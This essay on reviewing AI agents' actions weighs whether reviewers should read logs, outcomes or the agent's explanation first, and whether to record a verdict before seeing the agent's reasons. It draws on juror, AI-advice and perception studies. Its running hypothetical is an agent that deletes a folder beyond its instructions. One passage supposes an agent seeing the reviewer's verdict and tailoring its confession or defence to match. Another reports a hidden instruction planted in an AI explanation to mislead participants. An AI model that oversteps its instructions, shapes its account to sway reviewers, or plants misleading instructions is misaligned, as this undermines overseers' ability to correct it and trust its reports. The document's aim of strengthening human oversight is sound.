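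In a review of an AI's action, the developer who contests a verdict on the agent's behalf is the person most like the defence lawyer. A developer who would have asked for a severity score of 30 might ask for 60 after seeing a score of 80. The review team can prevent this by collecting the developer's account before revealing the score. We can't tell from experiments on lawyers whether an agent's own explanation would shift in the same way.

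### Early information about character

Reviewers often know something about an agent before they open the log, perhaps that it caused trouble last month. Cheung and Lagnado (2023), in *Defendant Character Influences Mock Juror Judgments of Blame, Guilt, and Punishment*, tested how long such background information keeps its influence. They presented a theft trial to 143 people in five stages and asked for ratings after each. At the second stage, a security guard recalled seeing the defendant either help an elderly woman with her bags or be rude to one. A third group heard nothing about his character. At the fourth stage, the helpful defendant was revealed to have no criminal record, while the rude one admitted to convictions for domestic violence and disorderly conduct.

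The guard's story immediately affected ratings of guilt, blame and intent, mostly by making people more lenient toward the good defendant. By the later stages, the groups' ratings had largely converged. Relative to where each group had started, people still wanted to punish the bad defendant more at the end, but the groups' final verdicts hardly differed.

People's views of what happened converged as they heard more about the case, which is encouraging. But the case was easy, with 121 of the 143 participants convicting, and character might have mattered for longer if the facts had been disputed. The punishment result is more worrying for reviewers who also decide sanctions, such as withdrawing an agent's permissions. An agent's record can be a good reason to restrict it, since the record may predict what the agent will do next, but it is a poor reason to call this particular deletion worse.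 Asking reviewers to judge the deletion and the sanction separately would at least show which judgement the record affected.

### AI summaries and customer reviews

In *First Impressions* (September 2026), Wang, Goyal and colleagues asked 278 people in the United States to consider buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants first read the seller's description, then either an AI summary of customer opinion or four customer reviews, and finally whichever they had not yet seen. After each stage they rated, on five-point scales, how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it. The researchers edited real Amazon summaries to make a positive and a negative version of each, so the summary sometimes agreed with the reviews and sometimes contradicted them.

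Wang and colleagues conclude that the first source anchored people's opinions and that only customer reviews could displace an existing anchor. Their fitted model implies that an AI summary shifted feelings about a product by 0.89 points in its own direction when it came first, but by only 0.39 when it came after the reviews. For intention to buy, the figures were 0.82 and 0.38. Customer reviews had about the same effect in either position. When the two sources disagreed, 46% of people's ratings of their feelings did not change after the AI summary, compared with 23% after the reviews.

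The results support the second half of that conclusion better than the first. If reviews still had their full effect after an AI summary, the summary can't have anchored people very firmly. The comparison of each source in each position was also exploratory, not planned in advance. No group saw everything at once, so it is unclear whether people gave the late summary too little weight. Someone who has just read four reviews may reasonably expect to learn less from a summary of reviews.

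Negative summaries had much more influence than positive ones, especially at the start. By the same model, a negative summary shown first lowered feelings by about 1.5 points, while a positive one raised them by about 0.3. Part of the reason may be that the seller's description had already made people fairly positive, so their feelings had more room to fall than to rise. People also misjudged what had influenced them in about 28% of cases, ranking the reviews as more helpful although the AI summary had moved them more. A reviewer who says that the agent's explanation made no difference could be wrong in the same way.

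For shoppers, the customer reviews are the underlying material, like the log, and the AI summary is a convenient account of it, like the message in which an agent sums up its work. But the shoppers had nobody to blame and were not spending their own money, and the AI had no conduct of its own to defend. An agent may also know something that the log doesn't show. An explanation that only repeats the log would probably have little effect on a reviewer who has already read it, just as the summaries had little effect on shoppers who had already read the reviews. Telling reviewers that the folder held exposed passwords could well have more effect, because that would be new to them.

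### Log first, outcome first or reasons first

For most reviews of finished work, it is best to start with the log, so that the reviewer can work out what the agent did before reading the agent's own description, which may be mistaken. The explanation can still persuade the reviewer after that, since Engel's mock jurors changed their views considerably when the exculpatory evidence came last. But if the log runs to hundreds of commands, the reviewer may be tired and have a settled view by the end, so it is better to show the relevant part, then the reasons, and keep both open for rereading. Whether the reviewer should also record a verdict before seeing the reasons is a separate choice.

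Showing the reasons first is quicker and can make a confusing log intelligible. A reviewer who knows about the passwords will check whether the folder was public, which they might not otherwise think to do. But they may also skip checking altogether. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that people who see an AI summary above their search results are less likely to click on the links. In their own experiment, the underlying reviews could correct an early summary, but every participant had to look at them. A review tool that puts reasons first should therefore require the reviewer to open the log before deciding. This order suits requests for permission better than investigations, because the reviewer needs to know what a command is for before allowing it.

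Reviewers often can't avoid seeing the outcome first, since an outage or a missing database usually starts the investigation. This is also the right order while the damage is still spreading, because someone has to contain it before anyone assigns responsibility. But it is the worst order for judging the agent's decision. If anchors work partly by bringing matching facts to mind, a reviewer who starts from a 30-hour outage will easily notice what the agent did wrong but find it harder to notice what it could not have known. Where possible, the organisation can give the case to a second reviewer who sees only what the agent could see when it acted, and reveal the damage after that person has judged the decision. The damage still matters for deciding what to repair and whom to compensate.

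An organisation with many similar cases can test the effect of order on its own reviewers instead of relying on studies of lawyers and shoppers. It can randomly assign reviewers to read either the log or the reasons first. If the verdicts differ between the two orders by more than chance would explain, high-stakes cases should go to two reviewers, one for each order.

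## Deciding whether to take a verdict before the AI gives its reasons

A reviewer who reads the log first will usually have an opinion about the deletion of the folder before opening the agent's explanation. In a *two-step review*, the reviewer enters that opinion as a verdict, sees the AI's advice or reasons, and then decides again. The alternative is to take a single verdict after the reviewer has seen everything.

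The argument for taking a verdict before the agent gives its reasons is that this protects the reviewer's independent judgement. Someone who has to tick "violation" or "no violation" has a reason to look at the log properly before the agent's description can shape what they notice. The organisation also learns what the reviewer thought unaided. If the only verdict comes after the explanation, nobody can tell whether the reviewer weighed the agent's reasons or accepted them without scrutiny.

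The argument against taking a verdict first is that reviewers may be reluctant to change it once it is recorded. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, cite research showing that people find it hard to reverse their decisions and tend to feel more regret when they do, even if the outcome improves. Reviewers also have to make two decisions per case, which may take longer.

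The experiments on this question all test AI advice, such as a prediction or a diagnosis, rather than an agent's account of its own action. Most compare people who record an answer first with people who see the AI's answer from the start. None includes a group that forms a view without recording it, so they can't separate the effect of forming a view from the effect of recording it.

### Early experiments

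In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) asked online participants to estimate how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested again before trial. Those who gave their own estimate before seeing an algorithm's were the most accurate group, although Fogliato's team describes the gain as marginal.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% across three designs meant to make people think first: one asked for a decision before the suggestion appeared, one imposed a 30-second wait, and one showed the suggestion only on request. Because Buçinca and colleagues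 pooled the three designs and found no significant differences among them, we can't attribute the improvement to deciding first in particular. The designs didn't raise accuracy over all the questions, and people tended to give the worst ratings to those that reduced over-reliance most.

The clearest sign that recording a first answer binds reviewers comes from a study by Fogliato and colleagues. They gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and asked which of 33 findings each one showed. Eleven saw the AI's answers immediately, and eight recorded their own first. After seeing the AI's answers, those eight changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, adopting the AI's answer in about 5% of disagreements. The AI was right on 94% of findings and these radiologists on 90%, which implies that the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of disagreements, so they passed up many corrections. They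 did not do much worse than the other group, and recording a first answer took no extra time. But eight people is a small group, and the tedium of going back through 33 answers per image may have discouraged revisions.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people who judged a case before seeing an AI's wrong assessment were not clearly more accurate in the end than people who saw the assessment first. The first experiment asked 150 people in Spain to rate the guilt of three defendants as low, medium or high on the basis of witness statements. In one case, a fictitious AI's assessment contradicted the statements. Among people who judged that case first, 66% were right before seeing the assessment and 43% were right afterward, compared with 34% of people who saw the assessment first. Of the 74 who judged first, only 10 fully agreed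 with the AI in the end, while 32 settled on "medium". A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, also found no clear difference between the groups once both had seen the AI's wrong answers.

The radiologists rarely changed their verdicts when the AI was probably right, while the Spanish participants changed theirs too often when it was wrong. How firmly people stick to a recorded verdict varies, so it is more useful to ask how often they switch when they should and when they shouldn't.

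### Predicting which students drop out

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) describes an online study in which 283 people predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Participants saw a student's grades, credits, family background and tuition debts, recorded a choice, then saw the AI's prediction and chose again. The researchers deliberately limited the AI to predicting 11 of the 15 outcomes correctly. Some participants saw only its prediction. The others also saw which facts had counted for and against it, shown by coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text.

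Participants were right 65.5% of the time on their own and 72.3% of the time after seeing the AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer in 42.9% of cases. They gave up a wrong answer for the AI's correct one 48% of the time and a correct answer for the AI's wrong one 34% of the time, so they could tell good advice from bad only to some extent.

The form of the explanation seemed to matter a great deal. Compared with no explanation, text multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 and a bar chart by 4.9, while highlighting made no clear difference, although all three conveyed the same kind of information. These estimates are very imprecise, with a plausible range for text of about 2 to 22. Some of the difference could also come from the new AI or the new participants, because Spillner and colleagues tested highlighting and no explanation in a first round, then text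 and bar charts in a second, and changed the AI in between. In the first round they chose the predictions in advance and created explanations to fit them, while in the second they used a real statistical model that they had deliberately weakened. Text also had much less effect on people who had used AI before.

People who thought for longer before their first choice were less likely to abandon it. Each doubling of that time was associated with 18% lower odds of switching. Spillner's team suggests that people become attached to a choice they have worked on. Greater accuracy doesn't seem to explain the effect, since first choices made in under two seconds were right 65.4% of the time and those that took more than 20 seconds were right 64.6% of the time. This makes attachment more plausible, though the figures cover all cases and not only the disagreements.

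Confidence has a similar effect. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that, in 206 disagreements between an AI and 27 people, the more confident people were in their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's. This held after controlling for whether each answer was right. It is sensible to keep a well-founded view, so this alone doesn't show a bias. But a reviewer who has studied a log for an hour may be both slow and confident, and will probably need a stronger explanation to change their mind than someone who has only glanced at it.

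In the second round, Spillner's team also hid an instruction in one of the explanations, telling participants to pick the wrong answer. Of those who saw that explanation, 87% missed the instruction. The researchers first thought people weren't taking the task seriously, but the instruction appeared in the easiest case, where every participant had already chosen the answer that the AI then gave. Participants also spent only about half as long on the AI's answer when it agreed with theirs. People who have recorded a verdict probably don't read reasons that seem to support it. This test could not show whether they read reasons that contradict it.

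This analysis was exploratory. Spillner's team designed the study to answer other questions and looked for these patterns after seeing the data, so the patterns need to be tested on new data. The team also ran a version in which 150 people saw the AI's prediction from the start, but left it out of this analysis. The switch rates therefore show how people behave after recording a choice, but not whether recording it made them more stubborn.

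### When hearing the AI improves accuracy

The two switch rates can be combined to find out when it helps to hear the AI at all. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one side is right whenever a person and an AI disagree, so every switch either corrects a mistake or creates one. Let p be the share of disagreements in which the AI is right. At the rates in the dropout experiment, the average change in accuracy per disagreement is:

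0.48p − 0.34(1 − p) = 0.82p − 0.34

Hearing the AI corrects more answers than it spoils only if the AI is right in more than about 41% of disagreements (0.34 / 0.82). If it is right in 30 out of 100 disagreements, hearing it corrects about 14 answers and spoils about 24, so people would do better to keep their first choices. If it is right in 60, hearing it corrects about 29 and spoils about 14.

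The AI in the experiment was well above the 41% break-even point. The overall switch rate of 42.9% implies that it was right in about 64% of disagreements, and hearing it gained people about 18 correct answers per 100 disagreements. Always following it would have gained 64 − 36 = 28. If p is the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, always following it is more accurate than letting people choose whenever p is above about 56%, because 2p − 1 is then larger than 0.82p − 0.34. Letting people hear the AI and decide for themselves is the most accurate policy only when p is between 41% and 56%.

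That is a narrow band, and it assumes that the switch rates stay the same as p changes. People who notice that an AI is often wrong will probably follow it less. The calculation also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If wrongly excusing a violation is three times as bad as wrongly condemning a justified action, the weighted rate of bad switches becomes 3 × 0.34 = 1.02, and the break-even point rises to 1.02 / 1.50, or 68%.

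For an agent that has deleted a folder, "the AI is right" would mean that its explanation is true and good enough to justify overturning the verdict. Nobody knows how often that happens. Suppose an agent offers a plausible reason after every deletion that a reviewer marks as a violation, but only one reason in five meets that standard. If reviewers switched at the rates in the dropout experiment, they would reverse about 10 unfair verdicts and 27 fair ones for every 100 explanations.

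Refusing to hear explanations would avoid those 27 errors but leave all 20 unfair verdicts uncorrected. Making reviewers more discerning is a better remedy. In general, the break-even point is the switch rate when the AI is wrong divided by the sum of the two switch rates. If a quick check of what the folder contained cut wrong switches from 34% to 10%, the break-even point would fall from 41% to 0.10 / 0.58, or 17%, and hearing the explanations would do slightly more good than harm.

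### Two faces and a contradiction

The break-even point compares hearing the AI late with not hearing it at all. Testing whether it is better to record a verdict first also requires a group that sees the AI's answer from the beginning. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) included such a group in three preregistered experiments. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right about 92.5% of the pairs.

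In Experiment 2, 86 people each judged 120 pairs. They judged 40 without AI and 40 with the AI's answer shown alongside the photographs. For the remaining 40, they decided first, saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs, and then decided again.

After a contradiction, they switched 43.58% of the time, almost exactly as often as the people predicting dropouts. But they were much better at choosing when to switch, doing so 59.17% of the time when the AI was right and 16.15% when it was wrong. At those rates, switching would help as often as it hurt if the AI were right in about 21% of disagreements.

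When the AI and a person disagreed, the AI was right only about 64% of the time, although it was right on about 92.5% of all pairs. People also got most of the pairs right, so they rarely disagreed with the AI when it was correct and usually did when it was wrong. An organisation that knows only its AI's overall accuracy therefore can't tell which side of the break-even point it is on.

Kokje and colleagues report that people followed the AI's advice less when they had already made a decision that contradicted it, even when the advice was correct. This is weak evidence that recording a verdict makes people stick to it, because the two conditions showed advice on different sets of pairs. In the decide-first condition, people saw advice only for pairs on which they had disagreed with the AI. In the other condition, they saw it for every pair, including the easy ones on which they would have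 agreed anyway.

Counting every pair reverses the result. People who decided first ended up agreeing with the AI more often, and went against its correct answers on 4.0% of pairs, compared with 5.6% when the answer was visible from the start. They got about 93% of pairs right overall, versus about 92%, a difference that could be due to chance. Kokje's team concludes that delaying advice reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance, though Experiment 2 gives little support to the claim about under-reliance.

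Deciding first had a different weakness here because people saw the AI's advice only if their answer contradicted it. If a person and the AI made the same mistake, nothing prompted the person to reconsider. This happened on 1.9% of pairs, about twice as often as wrong advice led someone to abandon a correct answer. These figures are rough because each person saw only three wrong AI answers per condition. A review tool that showed an agent's reasons only after a verdict of "violation" would have the same gap. A reviewer who wrongly approved an action would never see the agent mention that it had opened files without permission.

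Participants also rated their confidence after each contradiction, and they were most confident when they had rejected wrong advice. Those who had rightly accepted correct advice were no more confident than those who had made a mistake. A reviewer who rightly softens a verdict after hearing from an agent may feel uneasy too, and an organisation shouldn't treat that unease as a sign of error.

The two other experiments let people choose when to get help. In one, people asked for the AI's answer on 26.5% of pairs, and followed it more often than when it was shown without their asking. In the other, the answer was always visible, and people could ask for a score showing how similar the AI had found the two faces. They asked for it on 12.6% of pairs, and then followed the AI less. Neither option improved accuracy. Kokje's team thinks that people ask for an answer when they are unsure and for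 supporting evidence when they doubt the answer. A similarity score is a minimal explanation, but the result suggests that a reviewer who asks an agent to explain itself may already be sceptical.

### Clinicians who went first

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, preprint 2025, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026) reports a randomized trial that varied when doctors consulted a language model that could discuss its reasoning. The 70 participants were US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, who worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Some consulted a customised version of GPT-4 before making their own diagnosis. The others recorded a diagnosis first, pasted it into the AI along with the case, read the response and then revised or kept their answers. Doctors who didn't know which group an answer came from marked the results.

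The doctors who answered before consulting the AI scored 75% initially and 82% after consulting it. Those who consulted the AI first scored 85%. The three-point gap could easily be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points or more. On the most practical parts of each case, the final diagnosis and the next steps, the doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9% better, a statistically significant difference.

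Some doctors still revised answers they had already recorded. On those practical parts, Everett and colleagues found that scores rose in 52 cases after the doctor consulted the AI, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. These doctors were far more willing to revise than the veterinary radiologists, perhaps because they had a few answers to reconsider instead of 33, and because their AI gave arguments instead of a percentage.

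The AI's own independence declined more. It was instructed to analyse each case separately and disregard what the doctor had written, but it often repeated the doctor's ideas. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, and 3% when the AI had. So the slightly lower scores of the doctors who went first may be due less to stubbornness than to the AI partly repeating their initial opinions. Everett's team ran this analysis after the trial, on a small sample, but *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports the same kind of influence in simulations with eight models. Sharing a clinician's reasoning changed the models' recommendations, sometimes for better and sometimes for worse.

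When a reviewer records a verdict before reading the agent's reasons, the agent could see that verdict before it explains itself. An agent that learns it has been marked down for a violation may write a confession or a defence to match, and the reviewer would then be reading a reaction to the verdict. This is easy to prevent if the agent writes down its reasons as soon as it finishes the task and the review tool hides them until the reviewer has recorded a verdict. Follow-up questions should also leave out the verdict where possible.

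### When to record a verdict

Neither the face-matching experiment nor the clinician trial found a clear overall difference in accuracy between recording an answer first and seeing the AI from the start. Answering first seems to add a modest amount of time. The radiologists took no longer, and the doctors who answered first took 688 seconds per case against 631 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. After Everett's team excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, the gap grew to about 90 seconds. An organisation's decision therefore has to depend mainly on why it needs the first verdict.

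A first verdict is usually worth recording in an incident investigation, or when the outcome could be a serious sanction. Such cases are few, the reviewer has to study the log anyway, and somebody may later ask whether the reviewer simply accepted the AI's story. A first verdict is also useful when an agent's explanations are fluent but hard to check, because it shows which judgements depended on them. The reviewer should then read the explanation whatever the first verdict was, since the hidden instruction and the face-matching results both show how easily agreement can hide a problem.

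For routine permission requests, recording a verdict before the AI gives its reasons would mostly add clicks. Users of Claude Code already approve nearly all of these requests, and asking them to approve each one twice is unlikely to make them read more carefully. Reviewers also shouldn't have to give a verdict on an action they can't yet understand. A reviewer who sees an unfamiliar command with no stated purpose can only guess, and may then feel obliged to defend the guess.

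An organisation that is unsure can have a random half of its reviewers record a verdict after reading the log but before reading the agent's reasons, then check whether the two halves reach different final verdicts. If someone later establishes the facts of the disputed cases, the organisation can also use the early verdicts to estimate the two switch rates for the break-even calculation, one for disagreements in which the agent's account held up and one for those in which it didn't. With 100 disagreements of each kind, each rate would be accurate to within about 10 percentage points.

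## Recognising a verdict reached too early

A premature verdict is hard to recognise from a form, because reviewers may tick the same "violation" box whether they have already made up their minds or are still willing to hear why the agent deleted the folder.

The strongest evidence that late information can fail to change people's minds comes from death-penalty trials in the United States, where jurors hear much of the mitigating information only after they have convicted the defendant. These trials don't involve AI, but the jurors judge a real act and decide a real punishment, which participants in experiments on AI advice almost never do.

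### Guilt first, punishment second

In 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled that juries were imposing death sentences arbitrarily. Bowers recounts in *The Capital Jury Project* that some states responded by making death automatic for certain murders, while others kept the jury's choice but gave jurors guidelines. In 1976 the Court rejected the automatic sentences and approved the guidelines.

The laws that the Court approved split the trial into two phases. The jury first decides whether the defendant is guilty of a murder that can carry the death penalty. If it convicts, it hears further evidence and arguments in a penalty phase, receives new instructions from the judge, and chooses between death and a lesser sentence, usually life in prison.

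The split protects the verdict on guilt. A criminal record may matter to the sentence, but it could prejudice jurors who are still deciding whether the defendant committed this crime. The split also delays much of the evidence in the defendant's favour. Florida's list of mitigating circumstances includes youth, extreme emotional disturbance, pressure from another person and a minor part in someone else's crime. Jurors have to be willing to take such evidence into account, and the Court has ruled that anyone who would vote for death after every conviction can be removed from the jury at the defendant's request.

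Mitigating evidence in the penalty phase gives jurors a reason to punish the crime less severely, usually without changing the finding of guilt. In its explanation about the passwords, the agent similarly admits that it deleted the folder and offers a reason to judge the deletion less harshly.

### Jurors who had already decided

Bowers, Sandys and Steiner (1998), in *Foreclosed Impartiality in Capital Sentencing*, analysed three-to-four-hour interviews with 916 jurors from 257 capital trials in 11 states. Interviewers asked which punishment the juror had favoured at each of four points: after the guilty verdict but before any evidence about punishment, after the judge's sentencing instructions, at the jury's first vote on punishment, and at its final vote.

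Of the 864 jurors who answered the question about the earliest point, 48.3% already supported either a death sentence or a life sentence.

| | Favoured death early | Favoured life early |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all jurors | 28.6% | 19.7% |
| "Absolutely convinced" at that point | 67.3% | 60.2% |
| Same stand after the penalty phase | about 84% | about 73% |
| Same stand at all four points | 59.3% | 60.4% |
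| Changed only at the final vote | 19.3% | 7.7% |

Some of these jurors may have held their early opinion loosely, so an early stand isn't always a premature verdict. If we count only those who called themselves absolutely convinced, about 31% of all jurors had reached a firm decision before the penalty phase began. Nearly all the other early deciders said they were "pretty sure".

The penalty phase seems to have changed few of their minds. By the time the judge had given the sentencing instructions, only about one in six of the jurors who had favoured death early had switched to life or become undecided. More changed at the very end, but Bowers and colleagues attribute these changes mostly to a wish to avoid a hung jury.

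*Cross-Overs-Capital Jurors Who Change Their Minds About the Punishment* (Sandys) includes interviews with seven Kentucky jurors who were absolutely convinced before the penalty phase that the defendant should die, but whose juries chose a lesser sentence. Mitigating evidence was rarely the reason. One of the seven served at the retrial of a man who had raped and killed a shop clerk, after the first jury deadlocked. This juror gave up on a death sentence to prevent a second deadlock, said that none of about 40 possible aggravating and mitigating circumstances had made any difference, and still believed at the interview that the man deserved to die.

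Two other jurors in the same study switched from a life sentence to death. One held out until nearly the end, then gave way partly out of fear that the defendant could leave prison at 61 and still be dangerous, and partly because a higher court would automatically review a death sentence. Members of a panel reviewing an AI's actions might likewise change their votes to close a case, and the record would show a change of mind even though the agent's explanation had persuaded nobody.

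### Other reasons for standing firm

These figures suggest that many jurors closed their minds before they heard the mitigating evidence, which is how Bowers and colleagues interpret them. But jurors could have kept their positions for other reasons, and the interviews can rule out only some of these.

One problem is that the jurors were interviewed after the trial and had to remember what they thought during it. Sandys found two jurors who had sentenced a defendant to death but remembered choosing life. Among the jurors from the Kentucky retrial, the one who stopped favouring death recalled a divided first vote on the sentence, while four others recalled a unanimous one. Jurors who voted for death in the end may easily forget having hesitated, so the reported share who never wavered could be too high.

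Bowers and colleagues did check a related possibility, that jurors had adopted harsher attitudes after the trial to justify their vote. If so, the attitudes should have matched the final votes best. Instead, they matched the early stands best, and the link weakened as the trial went on. This is good evidence that the attitudes came first. It doesn't show whether jurors remembered their early stands accurately, because people with strong views about the death penalty might also wrongly remember having been sure from the start.

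Jurors' attitudes to the death penalty are another possible explanation. The interviewers asked whether death was the only acceptable punishment for each of seven kinds of murder. Among jurors who had favoured death early, 37% said it was for six or seven kinds, compared with 19% of undecided jurors and 8% of those who had favoured life. A juror who thinks every planned murder calls for death will probably vote for death no matter when they hear the mitigating evidence. But attitudes explain only part of the pattern. Bowers and colleagues estimate that removing jurors with these views would cut the share of early deciders from about five in ten to four in ten.

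Bowers and colleagues tested whether jurors who favoured death early had served on worse cases. They compared 39 features of the trials and crimes, such as fingerprint evidence, confessions and the number of victims. On 29 of the 39, these jurors differed from undecided jurors by less than three percentage points. But the comparison did not include the strength of the mitigating evidence. If the defence had little to offer in the penalty phase, it was reasonable for jurors to keep their early view.

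The undecided jurors' votes give a rough idea of how persuasive the mitigating evidence was to people who had waited for it. Between 51% and 67% of them finally voted for death, compared with between 65% and 81% of those who had favoured death early. (The ranges are wide because the paper lists only the most common paths through the four points.) The final votes understate the difference between the two groups, since most of these juries had to agree, but the evidence often failed to persuade the undecided jurors too.

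The interviews have no control group, so we can't tell how many of the jurors who favoured death early would have chosen the same sentence if they had heard everything at once. Bowers and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a firm early stand doesn't prove that a juror failed to consider what came later.

The results also seem to conflict with the mock theft trial run by Engel and colleagues, in which many people who leaned toward guilty changed their minds after seeing the exculpatory evidence. But that evidence bore directly on whether the employee took the money. Mitigating evidence doesn't change the facts of the crime; it gives jurors something to weigh against them. A juror can believe every word about a defendant's terrible childhood and still think that the murder deserves death. The same probably holds for agents, so reviewers are likely to be moved more when an agent disputes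 the facts, for example by saying "that command came from another program", than when it admits them and offers a good reason.

### Later interviews

*Affidavit of Wanda Foglia* gives later results from the same research programme, the Capital Jury Project. Foglia, a law professor who has worked on the project for about 25 years, wrote the affidavit as expert evidence for a death-penalty case in Kansas. By then the project had interviewed 1,198 jurors from 353 trials in 14 states. Of the 1,135 jurors in the table on early positions, 30.3% had favoured death before the penalty phase and 18.9% had favoured life. Of those who had favoured death, 70.4% said they were absolutely convinced.

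These percentages are almost the same as in 1998, largely because they include most of the same interviews. A follow-up on trials held between 1999 and 2009 in seven states is a better test. According to Foglia, it found similar percentages, but the affidavit doesn't give them. Foglia's margin of error of three percentage points or less is too small, because the researchers deliberately chose roughly equal numbers of trials ending in death sentences and life sentences, and because several jurors came from the same trial and had heard the same evidence.

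The affidavit is more useful on how jurors understood their instructions. Of the jurors, 44.6% hadn't understood that they could consider any mitigating evidence at all, and 49.2% thought it had to be proved beyond reasonable doubt. The law required death if the crime was "heinous, vile, or depraved", according to 43.9%. A juror who believes this will consider a difficult childhood irrelevant, however open-minded they are.

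A reviewer of an AI agent can end up in the same position. If the form asks only whether the agent broke an instruction, the exposed passwords can't change the answer, and a reviewer who sticks to "violation" is filling in the form correctly. Before concluding that a reviewer has a closed mind, a supervisor could first check whether the reviewer knew they were allowed to consider reasons, and how much proof they thought they needed.

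The procedure may even encourage early decisions. Before a death-penalty trial starts, lawyers and the judge ask potential jurors whether they could vote for death, to exclude those who never would. In an experiment by Craig Haney that Foglia describes, people who watched a video of jury selection that included this questioning were more likely to vote for death than people who watched the same video without it. Among the real jurors, 9.2% said the questions had made them think that death was probably or certainly the right sentence. An incident form whose first question is how severely to restrict the agent might have a similar effect, because the reviewer would consider the penalty before anyone had established whether the agent did wrong.

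### Confidence and contrary evidence

Foglia attributes the jurors' persistence to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information in favour of an opinion one already holds. Interviews can't show this happening, because they record only jurors' opinions, not how jurors weighed what they heard. Laboratory experiments can come closer by controlling how much evidence people get after a decision. The introduction to *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* mentions two experimental findings, that people become less sensitive to new information after making a choice and that they become more sensitive to a stimulus that agrees with the one before it.

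Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, studied the role of confidence using a task that gave people no moral or political reason to defend their answers. Participants watched a set of moving dots, decided whether the dots were moving left or right, and rated their confidence. They then saw a second set, which always moved in the same direction as the first, and answered again. Anyone who had made a mistake therefore had the evidence to correct it.

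In the first experiment, with 28 people, the researchers altered some of the displays, which made people slightly more confident but no more accurate. Those whose confidence rose most also tended to have the largest drop in how often they changed their minds, with a correlation of −0.69. This correlation comes from a small group and could partly reflect other differences between the participants, but it held after the researchers allowed for accuracy and speed, and it appeared in two further experiments.

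A more confident reviewer can be harder to move without being biased. Suppose one reviewer is 80% sure that the deletion was a violation and another is 95% sure, perhaps because the second has read more of the log. Both then hear an explanation that is four times as likely if the deletion was justified as if it was a violation. By Bayes' rule, the first reviewer should drop to 50%. The second should go from odds of 19 to 1 to odds of 4.75 to 1, or about 83%. The second reviewer moves only 12 points and still says "violation", but has given the explanation its full weight.

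Suppose another reviewer also starts at 95% but treats the same explanation as only 1.4 times as likely if the deletion was justified as if it was not. The odds fall to about 13.6 to 1, which leaves the reviewer at 93%. This reviewer has wrongly let confidence reduce the weight of the new evidence as well as set a high starting point.

Rollwage and colleagues tried to separate these two effects in a second experiment with 23 people. They fitted a model in which people accumulate evidence until they have enough to choose an answer. A confident person might start the second judgement closer to the original answer, like the reviewer at 83%, or accumulate contrary evidence more slowly, like the reviewer at 93%. The best-fitting model included both effects, and slower accumulation was the larger of the two.

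A third experiment recorded the magnetic fields produced by 25 people's brain activity as they did the task. After a choice made with low confidence, the signals still tracked a second set of dots that contradicted the choice. After a choice made with high confidence, the signals hardly tracked contradicting dots, although they tracked confirming dots well. This suggests that confident people were failing to take in the contrary evidence, rather than taking it in and judging it weak.

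The second set of dots was never misleading in these experiments, so ignoring it was always a mistake. But an agent's explanation may be false, and a confident reviewer who resists a false explanation is doing the job well. The task also takes seconds and gives participants no reasons to weigh, so we can't infer from it how strongly a reviewer will discount an explanation in words. But the experiments show that people can discount contrary evidence even when they have no stake in the answer, so a reviewer could do the same without disliking AI agents.

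People don't always neglect evidence against their choice. *How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making* (Boldt, Sun and Desender, 2025) reanalysed nine data sets in which 176 participants judged whether eight coloured shapes were on average red or blue. Their confidence depended more on the shapes that went against their answer than on those that supported it. Boldt and colleagues attribute this to those shapes being near the border between red and blue, where people are most sensitive to small differences. In a new experiment with 32 people, they moved the border and found that the same purple shapes affected confidence differently.

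Participants in this study saw all eight shapes before they chose, so the result doesn't contradict Rollwage's finding about evidence that arrives after a choice. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but both results fit the idea that people are more open to contrary evidence while they are still deciding.

### Signs that a supervisor can look for

A supervisor can't see whether a reviewer has stopped weighing evidence, only what the reviewer wrote and when. The best-supported warning sign is high confidence before the agent's reasons arrive. People changed their minds less often when they were highly confident, both in the dot experiments and in the disagreements with an AI described in the previous section. Jurors' early opinions, which were mostly firm, also tended to last, although the paper doesn't report whether the most certain jurors changed least. High confidence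 is a reason to look at the case again, but it isn't necessarily a mistake, because a clear log can justify it.

Another possible sign is certainty that rises without new evidence. If a reviewer is 80% sure after reading the log and 95% sure an hour later, the supervisor can ask what changed. There may be a good reason, such as a second command that the reviewer had missed. If the reviewer can name nothing new, the extra 15 points have no basis, but the dot experiments suggest that they could still make the reviewer harder to persuade.

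The juror interviews do not show that certainty grows in this way. Of the 245 jurors who favoured death early, 67.3% (165 people) were absolutely convinced at the time. Of the 205 who still favoured death after the penalty phase, 81.0% (166 people) were absolutely convinced. The percentage could have risen because less certain jurors stopped favouring death, without anyone becoming more certain. These jurors had also heard new evidence in the meantime. The case for treating unexplained certainty as a warning therefore rests only on Bayes' rule and the dot experiments.

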